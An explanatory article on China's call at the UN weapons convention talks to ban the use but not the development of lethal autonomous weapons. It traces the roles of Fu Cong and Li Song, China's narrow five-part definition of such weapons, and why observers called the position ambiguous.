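# Li Song and China's call to ban the use, but not the development, of autonomous weapons

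## What did China propose in 2018, and was it Li Song who proposed it?

On 13 April 2018, at a meeting in Geneva, China's delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a binding ban on using lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human action. It then told campaigners that the ban would not cover developing or producing them. Campaigners also call these weapons fully autonomous weapons or killer robots. The meeting was one of a series that governments have held in Geneva since 2014, under a United Nations arms treaty, to discuss what to do about them.

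Li Song did not make the 2018 proposal. Fu Cong was China's ambassador for disarmament affairs at the time. Li, a career arms-control diplomat, later succeeded him, inherited China's stance, and spoke for the country in the same talks.

### The treaty and the talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons because they cause unnecessary suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its rules on specific weapons are in protocols, legally binding agreements that each cover one class of weapon and bind only the states that accept them. Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a review of 2018 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, count 125 member states and five protocols. The first three protocols date from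 1980 and cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, landmines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. Members added a protocol on blinding lasers in the 1990s and one on explosive remnants of war in 2003. These additions are a precedent for a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons.

Creating a new protocol is slow. Members consider proposals at review conferences, which they hold about every five years. According to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), one of the two main committees at the December 2016 conference had only additional protocols on its agenda. Between review conferences, members meet once a year and decide what their expert groups may do. A group with a mandate to discuss cannot negotiate, so the members have to agree on a mandate to negotiate before anyone drafts a treaty text.

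The expert group on autonomous weapons is the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). According to *Five years of campaigning, CCW continues*, by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (the Campaign), more than 80 states took part in three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016, set up the GGE at the end of 2016, and convened it for the first time in November 2017. Despite its name, the GGE is open to any interested state, as well as UN agencies, the International Committee of the Red Cross and registered non-governmental organisations. Mary Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, counted 84 countries at the April 2018 session. She attended as coordinator of the Campaign, a coalition of non-governmental organisations founded in 2013 to get these weapons banned. The open attendance matters here because the Campaign got China to spell out the limits of its proposal.

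The CCW also makes all its decisions by consensus, so in practice any one member state can block a decision. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) reproduces the GGE's instructions for that year, which were to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". For example, Boulanin and colleagues report that in November 2018 the members cut the GGE's meeting time for the following year from ten days to seven because Russia insisted on it. A larger example is landmines, where the CCW's amended protocol fell short of a ban, so supporters of a ban made a separate treaty outside the CCW.

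In 2018 the members had not agreed on what LAWS are. Some delegations thought a working definition was essential, while others thought the talks should go ahead without one. Most states that spoke thought the degree of human involvement sets these weapons apart but, according to Boulanin and colleagues, could not agree on what that meant in practice. China was firmly among those that wanted a definition first.

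### China's papers of 2016 and April 2018

China had publicly supported a treaty well before the 2018 announcement. China's *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (December 2016) contains the fullest argument for one.

China based its argument on the existing laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. It doubted that an autonomous weapon could meet the first requirement and stated flatly that such a weapon could not meet the second. It also thought it would be difficult to hold anyone accountable for what the weapon did. Many states already review new weapons for legality before adopting them. China considered these reviews insufficient because they vary from one state to another and their findings are not legally binding, though several governments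 regard them as a sufficient safeguard. To fill this legal gap, China backed a binding protocol "on issues related to the use of LAWS" and named the CCW's existing ban on blinding lasers as the model.

In its 2016 paper, China warned that developing and using LAWS would make war cheaper and easier to start, and so more frequent. But the protocol it proposed was to deal only with use, and until states found a solution, China asked them to be cautious in using the weapons, above all against civilians. It did not ask them to stop building the weapons. The outline of a use-only ban (a rule that forbids using a weapon but leaves states free to research, develop and produce it) was therefore in place sixteen months before the announcement. The paper does not explicitly say that development would remain lawful. Nor does it use the word "ban", although its choice of the laser protocol as a model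 suggests one, since that protocol prohibits use and transfer.

In the 2016 paper, China also wanted a strict definition of the human role in operating a weapon and dismissed "meaningful human control" as too vague. That phrase is central to the Campaign's case, so China and the Campaign disagreed about how to define human control even when both were asking for a treaty.

China's next position paper is dated 11 April 2018, in the middle of that month's GGE session. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military at the Center for a New American Security, compared it with the earlier paper in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). She found that the new paper no longer included support for a protocol. China instead asked for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms", which commits nobody to a treaty. It also defined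 LAWS very narrowly and asked that the talks avoid any prejudged outcome that might "impede the development of AI technology". A delegate comparing the two papers on 12 April could reasonably have concluded that China was backing away from a treaty.

### The announcement of 13 April

The next day, the last of the session, China went further than it ever had. Delegates were discussing whether to respond to the weapons with a binding treaty, a political declaration, practical measures under existing law, or nothing new. Kania quotes China's delegation as announcing its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a new CCW protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems".

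It is unclear how this statement fits with the paper from two days earlier. They do not strictly contradict each other, since the paper leaves out support for a protocol but does not oppose one. Officials may also have finished the paper before they settled what the delegation would announce. The spoken statement is the stronger commitment.

Mary Wareham (2018), in *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, welcomed the announcement the same day and told delegates that China had expressed this desire "for the first time". That is accurate for the offer to negotiate and conclude a prohibition, but less accurate for the general idea, given what China had written in 2016.

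Her statement also contains the earliest record of the limit. The Campaign had put questions to the delegation, and Wareham reported that "China has confirmed that its ban call is limited to use only". In her longer report on the session, from 28 June, she wrote more explicitly that the delegation had said it "supports banning use of fully autonomous weapons, but not development or production". The Campaign still added China to its list of countries calling for a ban that week, along with Austria, Colombia and Djibouti, which brought the total from 22 to 26. In the 21 May version of the list, China's name has an asterisk, with a note that repeats the limit.

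All the evidence for the second half of that formula, the part about development and production, seems to go back to the Campaign. Kania credits the Campaign for it. Boulanin and colleagues repeat it, but their footnote cites China's April paper and its definition of LAWS, not a record of the exchange. The official United Nations report on the session doesn't confirm it either. The report lists a proposal for a binding instrument "stipulating prohibitions and regulations" without naming a country, and that wording comes from a paper by the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries.

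China does not seem to have put the exemption for development in writing. The 2016 paper comes closest, with its protocol on "use", but it exempts nothing. In a working paper, China (2022) asks countries to "develop and use" military AI prudently. The request implies that development will continue, but it concerns military AI in general rather than the scope of a ban. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW's annual meeting that November, contains neither the call for a ban on use nor the exemption for development.

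Still, the Campaign's account is probably accurate. The Campaign wanted a permanent member of the Security Council on its list and had no reason to invent a qualification that made China's support less impressive. Wareham also reported the answer in open session, within hours of the announcement, so the Chinese delegation could have asked for the floor if it thought it had been misquoted. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), a list of speakers compiled by a disarmament project of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, shows no Chinese speaker after her that day.

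The proposal had no immediate effect. Boulanin and colleagues note that China was the first permanent member of the Security Council to support a ban, and the other four opposed it. At the April session, France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law. Any one of them could have blocked negotiations under the consensus rule. In November the members renewed the GGE's existing mandate for discussion and gave it a shortened schedule of seven days.

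### Who spoke for China

Nobody seems to have recorded who made the announcement. Reaching Critical Will's list for 13 April includes China twice, near the start and near the end of the debate, but identifies the speaker only as "Mr." each time. Both Wareham and Kania attribute the words to the delegation.

The ambassador at the time was Fu Cong. According to the United Nations' *New Permanent Representative of China Presents Credentials*, a notice on his later appointment in New York, Fu was China's deputy permanent representative in Geneva from 2014 to 2018 and worked mainly on disarmament. A United Nations (2018) list of participants names him as head of China's delegation to a meeting on biological weapons that year. He may have delivered the statement of 13 April himself, or a more junior diplomat may have done it, since ambassadors do not attend every meeting. For example, the first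 name under China in the United Nations (2018) list of participants for a CCW conference that November is a counsellor, Ji Haojun.

Li Song's dates rule him out as the ambassador behind the proposal, though his UN biography alone does not settle the question. The UN Information Service (2023) published the short biography when he moved to Vienna. He had spent much of his career on arms control, including six years as a deputy director-general in the foreign ministry's arms control department. He was deputy head of China's embassy in South Africa from 2015 to 2018, and was then in Geneva from 2018 to 2023. Based on these dates alone, he could have arrived by April 2018.

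China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) announced in February 2019 that Li had become deputy permanent representative in Geneva and ambassador for disarmament affairs, "replacing Fu Cong". China Daily reported the same news on 3 February. Since Li took over directly from Fu, who was in Geneva until some point in 2018, Li most likely arrived late that year, a few months before the public notice. He could conceivably have attended the April 2018 session in some other capacity, but nothing suggests that he did. The participants' list from the United Nations (2019) confirms that he was head of the Chinese delegation by the GGE's 2019 session.

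When China announced Li's appointment, the formula was about a year old and the preference for a protocol on use was more than two years old. In anything he later told the GGE about banning these weapons, he was representing a government that had already chosen its wording.

Li left Geneva in early 2023 and presented his credentials as China's permanent representative to the UN in Vienna on 28 February. Shen Jian was ambassador for disarmament affairs by that year's CCW meeting, according to the United Nations (2023) list of participants. In August 2026, three months before the CCW's next review conference, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that Li Chijiang would replace Shen.

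## What did Li Song himself say about developing and using such weapons?

Li Song does not seem to have repeated the call for a ban on use in any published speech he made as ambassador. He asked countries to show restraint in developing AI weapons, which is much weaker than calling for a ban. He does not seem to have said publicly that development should stay legal either, although in the main paper he presented, China assumed that countries would keep developing advanced weapons.

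Li Song himself said little on the subject. Most of the detail is in two Chinese government papers that he presented to the CCW in December 2021 and November 2022. They state China's position, and he may or may not have helped write them.

### Speeches before December 2021

In his first year as ambassador, Li spoke about nuclear weapons at the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. According to *Li Song Elaborates on China's Stance on Nuclear Disarmament* (2019), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary of his 22 October speech, he said that China advocates the "complete prohibition and thorough destruction" of nuclear weapons. This is much stronger than anything he later said about autonomous weapons, though it is fairly easy for a nuclear power to say about a distant goal.

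Li discussed AI together with cyberspace, outer space and biology in a speech on 8 September 2020 at the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where governments negotiate arms control treaties (Li, 2020, *中国裁军大使李松在日内瓦裁谈会9月8日全会上的发言*, in Chinese). He stressed that new technologies in these fields have both civilian and military uses, and accused "some countries" of turning them into weapons to gain an advantage. He thought this could upset the strategic balance, create new risks of conflict, endanger human survival, and raise legal and ethical problems.

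Li proposed that governments set up an authoritative scientific body to assess the military uses of new technology, and then explore negotiating international norms for them. He also wanted codes of conduct for scientists and reasonable rules for high-risk research. So he was willing, in principle, for governments to regulate research as well as the use of finished weapons. But his only example was biology, where China had proposed a model code for scientists, and he did not mention LAWS.

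China was still asking for a treaty on LAWS in this period, though it is unclear whether Li did so personally. At the GGE's September 2020 session, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) noted "China's suggestion to emulate the CCW protocol on blinding lasers". The Campaign also reported that, in a UN debate before the 2021 review conference, China recommended that the CCW continue its talks "with the purpose of negotiating a legally-binding international instrument". Neither account names the speaker, but as ambassador, Li was presumably responsible for both statements.

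The comparison with lasers is the closest Li came to a use-only limit in his first years in the post. The laser protocol does not cover development, so a LAWS protocol modelled on it would implicitly leave development legal.

### The position paper of December 2021

On 13 December 2021, the opening day of the CCW's sixth review conference, Li presented the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists it as a working paper, which means it states a government's views and does not bind any country, including China.

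Li described China's 2021 paper as the country's first proposal to regulate military AI and the first of its kind under the CCW, according to Xinhua (2021), China's state news agency. This is true only of military AI in general, since China had already submitted papers on LAWS in 2016 and 2018. The 2021 paper does not mention LAWS, a noticeable omission at a conference where governments were deciding what to do about them. The Holy See's working paper, the next on UNODA's list, was entirely about LAWS.

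In the paper, China asks countries to hold policy dialogues and work towards "a universal international regime", with "frameworks and norms based on broad consensus". Such a regime could include a treaty, but the paper does not mention or require a legally binding instrument.

The paper contains both reminders of existing law and requests that countries are free to ignore. China doesn't say which are which, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

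| Stage | What China asks of countries | Existing duty or voluntary? |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Show more "self-restraint" in AI research and development | Voluntary |
| Research and development | Make sure that new weapons comply with the laws of war | Existing duty |
| Development, deployment and use | Observe "national or regional ethical norms" | Voluntary, and the norms differ by country |
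| The weapon's whole life cycle | Include "necessary human-machine interaction" | Voluntary |
| Deployment and use | Keep weapons under human control and try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time | Voluntary, unless existing law already implies it |
| Deployment and use | Avoid "premature use" of technologies that may have serious consequences | Voluntary |
| Use | Comply with the laws of war and prevent indiscriminate effects | Existing duty |
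| Use | Never use military AI to start a war | Mostly an existing duty, since the UN Charter forbids aggression |
| Use | Treat humans as finally responsible, set up accountability mechanisms and train operators | Partly an existing duty, since countries must already prosecute serious war crimes |

Of the paper's requests, the one for human control comes closest to a ban. China writes that weapons "must be under human control", which is firmer than its language on most other points. In April 2018 it had defined LAWS partly as weapons that cannot be stopped once they start. No country could deploy such a weapon and keep it under human control, so a sympathetic reader could find an implied ban on LAWS in the paper.

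Writing "must" in a working paper would not be enough, however, because China neither defines human control nor offers a way to check whether a country has kept to it. "Human control" is also vaguer than "meaningful human control", which China rejected in 2016.

China's view of development is clearest in the passage on military policy, where it asks countries not to use AI to start wars or pursue hegemony "while developing advanced weapon systems and enhancing their legitimate defense capabilities". China thus treats developing advanced weapons as normal and legitimate.

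Outside commentators disagreed about how significant the paper was. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) dismissed it as "gibberish". The headline is correct, but no position paper could have prevented China from building anything. The Takshashila Institution's *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, read the paper as saying that countries should discuss "and perhaps eschew" turning AI into weapons. That reading is too generous, given what China wrote about advanced weapon systems. The commentary also suggested that Beijing wanted to look like a responsible power, which is plausible, since the paper required no sacrifice from China. Zhao (2021), in *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech*, reported a loftier official explanation from the foreign ministry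 spokesman Wang Wenbin, who said that China's aim was to promote "AI for good".

Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* lists further Chinese statements on 15 and 16 December but does not name the speakers. The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Digital Watch's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons to continue work in 2022* reports that governments gave the GGE ten days of meetings in 2022 to consider proposals and possible measures.

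### Restraint and prohibition

Li's most specific remark about development comes from his speech presenting the paper. The full text does not seem to be public, but the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* quotes him as saying, "Countries, especially great powers, should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems."

This is slightly stronger than the paper, in which China asks for self-restraint in "AI research and development activities" and separately urges "major countries" to be prudent with military AI. Li combined the two and explicitly applied the call for restraint to weapons.

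China is also a great power, so the request covers it, but Li was probably thinking mainly of the United States. He went on to oppose using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", and two months earlier, in its *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion* (2021), China's delegation to the UN had accused the United States by name of pursuing "absolute military advantage".

Restraint differs from a prohibition mainly because nobody can say when a country has failed to show it. A treaty that prohibited developing LAWS would have to define the weapons and list the forbidden activities, such as designing, testing or producing them. A country that did any of these would break the treaty, whatever its reasons. Restraint is a matter of degree, and each country judges its own. For example, a government that built a thousand autonomous drones could claim restraint because it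 could have afforded ten thousand.

A call for restraint could still do some good if rival powers slowed down in response to each other. It is also compatible with a ban on use, since countries could agree never to use LAWS and also promise to develop them slowly. In December 2021, as far as the record shows, Li asked only for restraint.

China was willing to demand stronger commitments on other weapons. In its October 2021 statement, the Chinese delegation to the UN called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty to prevent an arms race in outer space, and insisted that "voluntary measures" should not replace it. That December, China proposed mostly voluntary measures for military AI.

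### The speech and the ethics paper of 2022

The same contrast appears in *Statement at the General Debate* (Li, 2022), a speech Li gave to the First Committee on 11 October as head of the Chinese delegation. On outer space, he said the fundamental solution was "to negotiate and conclude a legally-binding arms control instrument". On AI, he said countries should not ignore the security risks of its growing military use, and asked for "governance frameworks and norms based on broad consensus". He did not mention LAWS or a ban.

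This does not prove that China had given up on a treaty, because the speech covered all of arms control, from Iran's nuclear programme to small arms in Africa, and gave AI only one short paragraph. But Li did ask for a binding instrument on space and chose not to ask for one on AI weapons.

On 16 November 2022, Li presented China's second paper, the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022), to the CCW's annual meeting. According to Xinhua (2022), he told the meeting that China wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, controllable" and called it "the most representative disruptive technology".

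The ethics paper is about AI in general. In it, China refers to its 2021 paper on military AI as background, but the recommendations on regulation, research, use and international cooperation do not mention weapons. The paper is easy to mistake for one about weapons because Li submitted it to a weapons meeting. China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications* (2022), a summary on a website about Chinese law, makes this mistake in its headline.

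China's recommendations treat research and use differently, however. For research, China wants governments to make developers "strengthen self-discipline", review their work for ethical problems, avoid using risky technologies prematurely and keep AI under human control. For use, it wants governments to "prohibit" applications of AI that violate laws, regulations, ethics or standards. The 2018 formula also applied a prohibition only to use, but the resemblance is loose because these are rules for governments to impose at home, and most of what they would prohibit is already illegal. China asked for "international agreement" on AI ethics and for widely accepted norms but, as in 2021, not for a binding treaty.

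### Li's words and the 2018 formula

Li's published statements contain neither the ban on use that China offered in 2018 nor the exemption for development and production. His language on use is softer than the 2018 announcement, because complying with existing law and keeping humans in control fall short of a new prohibition. He was a little more demanding on development, since he did ask countries to hold back.

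The change probably reflects the government's choice of words more than Li's own views. In October 2025, more than two years after Li left Geneva, the Chinese delegation to the UN repeated the call for restraint in developing AI weapons almost word for word in its statement *中国代表团在第80届联大一委关于常规武器的专题发言*.

Li never stated the exemption for development, so he never directly defended it. His speeches and the papers contain two main arguments that would support it.

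One reason to allow development is self-defence. The 2021 paper refers to "legitimate defense capabilities", and in a working paper on LAWS, the Chinese government (2022) asked countries to balance "legitimate defense development and humanitarian concerns". On this view, a country may need advanced weapons to protect itself, and a ban on developing them could leave it exposed to rivals that cheat or never join. This argument supports developing the weapons themselves, but it is hard to reconcile with a sincere ban on use, since a weapon that a country is never allowed to use adds little to its defence, except as a deterrent or as insurance in case the ban collapses.

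The other argument is that the technology has civilian uses. In the 2021 paper, China cites the "dual-use nature" of AI and defends "the rights of all countries to technological progress and peaceful uses". Li argued similarly in September 2020, when he condemned "technology decoupling" and a "technology cold war" and said that developing countries should share equally in scientific progress. In October 2022 he raised peaceful uses again and promised a new draft resolution on them. Much of this seems to be a complaint about restrictions on technology exports to China rather than about what a weapons treaty should cover.

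The civilian argument is only a partial reason to exempt development from a ban. The same image-recognition software could guide a delivery drone or a weapon, so banning the underlying research would do a lot of damage. But assembling autonomous weapons in a factory serves no peaceful purpose. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons forbid countries to develop or produce the weapons while protecting peaceful research in the same fields. China belongs to both, and in his October 2022 speech Li urged the United States to stop blocking talks on a way to verify compliance with the biological weapons treaty.

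## Why did observers call China's position ambiguous?

Observers called China's position ambiguous mostly because China defined the weapons so narrowly. In April 2018 it offered to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), but its definition covered few weapons that any army would want. China also left it unclear which activities a treaty would forbid and when it wanted negotiations to begin.

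### The five characteristics

China set out its definition in the position paper of 11 April 2018, two days before the announcement. The paper lists five characteristics of LAWS, and Kania quotes most of the wording:

1. **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough payload, such as explosive, to kill.
2. **Autonomy:** "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task".
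3. **Impossibility of termination:** "once started there is no way to terminate the device".
4. **Indiscriminate effect:** the device will "execute the task of killing and maiming regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. **Evolution:** the device learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

Autonomy alone is close to what most people mean by an autonomous weapon. But with the other four added, the list describes a machine that nobody can switch off, that kills whoever is there, and that learns things its makers did not expect. A commander would have little use for it, since it could just as easily kill friendly troops. The laws of war forbid indiscriminate attacks, so using it would already be illegal.

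Evolution is the hardest characteristic to test, because a government can't easily know before deploying a weapon whether it will exceed expectations, and China did not specify whose expectations count. The requirement does usefully separate LAWS from landmines, which the CCW already covers in another protocol. An old-fashioned landmine is lethal, works without a human, usually cannot be switched off remotely, and kills whoever steps on it, so it lacks only the ability to learn. But the requirement also excludes every autonomous weapon whose software stays the same after it leaves the factory.

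### Acceptable and unacceptable weapons

In 2018, the five characteristics defined LAWS as a whole. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the GGE, proposed sorting autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which countries would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. The five characteristics, slightly reworded, now described the unacceptable category.

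An acceptable weapon could be highly autonomous, but it would always have to be under human control, comply with the laws of war, and allow people to suspend it at any time. The regulation would be light, since China wanted countries to "decide on their own specific measures" according to their national situation.

This changed what China meant by LAWS. In its reply to a request for governments' views, reproduced in a United Nations report (2024), China wrote of classifying LAWS as acceptable or unacceptable. Under the 2018 definition, no LAWS could be acceptable, because every one would kill indiscriminately and be impossible to stop. A promise to ban LAWS therefore covers all of them under the 2018 definition but only some under the later one.

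The list of five characteristics that Kania quotes from the 2018 paper does not settle whether a weapon must have all five to be banned, so this is less clear than critics suggest. Kania took all five to be necessary, which would mean that LAWS did not include a weapon with a failsafe for shutting it down, or one that had limited human involvement and could tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones.

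In the 2022 paper, China wrote that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five. In the next paragraph, it suggested a legal instrument to prohibit weapons "with all of the five characteristics". Strictly speaking, having all five is therefore sufficient for a ban, but not necessary. The loose wording may partly come from translation, since an earlier version of the text, China (2022), has the same wording and is labelled "Unofficial Translation".

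Still, the most natural reading is that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned. China named no smaller combination that would be enough, and one characteristic alone cannot be, since a ban based only on lethality would cover ordinary rifles. The phrase "not limited to" could narrow the ban rather than widen it, because if a weapon must have every characteristic on the list, adding a sixth would ban fewer weapons.

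### An illustration with three weapons

Three hypothetical weapons show what this means in practice. The first is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. It selects which enemy vehicle to attack without human input, but its operator can recall it. The second is a sentry gun that guards a fence. It fires at armed intruders but not at unarmed people, and nobody can stop it once it is activated. Neither weapon learns in the field. The third weapon has all five characteristics.

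| Test | Recallable loitering munition | Unstoppable sentry gun | Weapon that meets all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No, because the operator can intervene | Yes | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate effect | No | No | Yes |
| Evolution | No | No | Yes |
| **Banned if all five are required?** | **No** | **No** | **Yes** |
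| **"Acceptable" under the 2022 paper?** | Probably | No, because nobody can suspend it | No |

The ban would cover only the third weapon. The sentry gun fits neither of the two categories China proposed, because it fails the test for acceptable weapons but lacks two of the characteristics of unacceptable ones.

A sympathetic reader could argue that any weapon that fails the test for acceptable weapons is unacceptable, so countries should prohibit the gun. China's ban would then be fairly broad, covering every autonomous weapon that people cannot suspend or control. On the stricter reading, it would cover almost nothing. China does not seem to have said which reading it meant.

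The loitering munition is harder to classify than the table suggests. Its designers gave the operator a way to recall it by radio, but nobody could stop it if an enemy jammed the signal. China did not explain whether its test depends on the weapon's design or on what happens in battle.

The GGE later addressed a similar problem in its working description of LAWS. According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, the chair recorded that the description depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. It covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, and does not require them to be unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to learn. All three weapons in the table would probably qualify. The comparison is imperfect because the GGE was describing the weapons under discussion, and countries could still prohibit only some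 of them.

Even lethality is disputed as a criterion. In its 2024 reply to the United Nations, China insisted on keeping it, to avoid confusing LAWS with autonomous weapons in general. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that a household hammer can be lethal or not depending on how it is used, so it focuses instead on whether designers meant a weapon to be lethal. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Panama's delegate objected that a civilian attacked by an autonomous weapon might lose a limb and survive. China's wording partly answers this objection, since it mentions "maiming" as well as killing and requires only that the payload be sufficient to kill.

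### Was the ambiguity deliberate?

Kania suspected that the ambiguity was deliberate. Four days after the announcement, she described China's position as "strategic ambiguity", meaning that China could sound sympathetic to a ban while remaining free to develop the weapons.

Kania's most striking evidence was that, on the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force released details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms. She concluded that the diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop China from building such weapons. This is right, but the contest did not contradict the announcement, since China had told campaigners that it would not ban development. It is also unclear whether the drones would have met the five characteristics. The contest is good evidence that the Chinese military wanted autonomous swarms, but weaker evidence that the diplomats were insincere.

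The April 2018 paper did not mention a protocol, which Kania also saw as part of China's preference for keeping its options open. China brought up a protocol two days later, but it was still defending the five characteristics in 2024.

Kania then compared this definition with the one in the Chinese military's own 2011 dictionary, which defines an artificial intelligence weapon as one that uses AI to automatically "pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets", and gives military robots as an example. The dictionary's definition is much broader than the five characteristics. The two definitions can coexist because the dictionary describes a type of weapon and does not propose banning it. Kania also acknowledged that military thinking had moved on since 2011. However, a weapon that can "distinguish" enemy targets is not indiscriminate, so a weapon that worked as the dictionary describes would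 fall outside China's ban.

Kania suggested that China might have taken this position to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about killer robots. The Chinese military has a concept of "legal warfare", which includes using law to restrict an adversary and damage its legitimacy. Kania saw a precedent in cyberspace, where China denounced American "hegemonism" while developing its own offensive capabilities.

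This is plausible, and Chinese diplomats later criticised the United States over military AI. But Kania raised it only as a possibility and had no direct evidence of what Chinese officials intended. She also cited research by the political scientist Iain Johnston showing that China has sometimes joined arms control treaties that constrained it, so its support for a ban need not be a trick.

Kania's own best counterargument is the culture of the Chinese military, which prizes central control and hesitates to give even its human officers much independence. The military must also remain loyal to the Communist Party, so it has political as well as practical reasons to distrust unpredictable machines. Kania therefore thought it unlikely to deploy fully autonomous weapons.

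If the Chinese military does not want weapons that it cannot stop, China's support for a ban is more believable, but the ban is also less valuable because China gives up very little by promising not to use them. Kania thought the military was more comfortable with weapons that a human supervises, and can intervene to stop, without directly controlling each attack. China's 2022 proposal would probably allow such weapons.

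Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, also call China's position "ambivalent", because China supports a ban but defines the weapons narrowly enough to protect uses of AI that it considers beneficial. They explain this differently, as the result of competing practices in China's economy, science, defence and diplomacy that shape its policy.

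The public record does not show whether the ambiguity was a deliberate strategy or a compromise among institutions. Poor coordination explains the mismatch between the paper of 11 April and the announcement of 13 April slightly better than strategy does. China kept its definition consistent for several years, which suggests that it was content with the definition, whatever its origin.

### Does the definition leave most weapons free?

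Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, criticised the definition in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, a March 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at the US military academy. He argued that by requiring all five characteristics at once, China had drawn a "remarkably narrow line" that excludes many emerging weapons, including ones it is developing. He found no change in this threshold through the GGE's 2025 sessions.

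Mako's most important point is that a weapon could fall outside the ban and still be dangerous. It might fail to tell civilians from soldiers in a crowded city, or misjudge whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm. It would also be harder to hold a commander responsible for an attack that the weapon largely carried out by itself. China reviews the legality of its new weapons but reveals little about how it does so, which makes the reviews hard for outsiders to check. Mako acknowledged that other major powers are secretive too.

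China could fairly reply that it would not leave weapons without all five characteristics unrestricted, because it wants countries to regulate them and keep them under human control. But each country would choose its own rules, so the regulation would depend heavily on governments' willingness to restrain themselves. Mako's criticism still applies in a slightly weaker form, since most autonomous weapons would fall outside the international ban and be subject largely to national rules.

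Some Chinese delegates to the GGE told academic researchers that they did not consider the definition narrow, because weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in the United States. This is a reasonable defence of the autonomy requirement, but it does not explain why a weapon with no human oversight should also have to be indiscriminate and able to learn before countries ban it.

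In the 2022 paper, China argued that autonomy at one stage of an attack does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate. A reconnaissance drone might fly itself while people do all the killing. China therefore worried that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defences and even restrict peaceful technology. Czechia raised a similar concern in the 2026 United Nations debate, warning against a description of LAWS that would automatically include missile defences and systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire, which have to react very quickly.

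These are good reasons not to ban autonomy in general, but they do not require a definition as narrow as the five characteristics. A treaty could exempt defensive systems that shoot down missiles and still prohibit a gun that fires at people and cannot be stopped.

The best argument for a narrow definition is that major powers might accept it. A ban matters most if the countries able to build the weapons join it, and China warned in 2022 that broader discussions would produce more disagreement. The blinding laser protocol, China's model, is also narrow and prohibits only lasers designed to blind people permanently. A similarly modest treaty on LAWS could establish that some weapons are unacceptable, and countries could extend it later.

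So far, the narrow definition has not produced an agreement. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that CCW members could not agree in November 2026 on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. It is still unclear whether the major powers would reject China's version, because governments never negotiated its terms. Kania warned in 2018 that a narrow treaty, by banning only the most extreme weapons, might implicitly legitimise all the others.

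### Which activities, and when?

In 2018, China proposed banning only the use of autonomous weapons, but its position on development later became less clear. In the 2022 paper, China suggested an instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems", without mentioning use. Its 2024 reply to the United Nations has similar wording. Read literally, this wording could also ban developing and producing them.

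That was probably not China's intention, since both documents again name the blinding laser protocol, which leaves development legal, as the model.

An exemption for development matters more when combined with the narrow definition. Under a use-only ban, a country could build and stockpile even a weapon with all five characteristics. The ban would not cover a weapon with an off switch, so a country could also build one and plan to disable the switch in wartime. For some weapons this might take only a software change, which other countries would be unlikely to notice in advance.

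China has also been vague about timing. In 2018 it wanted to "negotiate and conclude" a protocol. By October 2024, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it wanted a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe" and hoped countries would agree on definition and scope as soon as possible. A year later it took a similar position, explicitly putting agreement on these questions before negotiations.

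Waiting for agreement on a definition of the weapons could postpone treaty negotiations indefinitely, because other countries dispute China's own definition. Even so, it is reasonable to want to know what a treaty will ban before negotiating it. Ireland's delegate took the opposite view in the United Nations debate of 2026, calling it "futile" to seek a watertight description of the weapons before negotiations start.

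## How does China's position differ from that of ban-advocating states and the Campaign?

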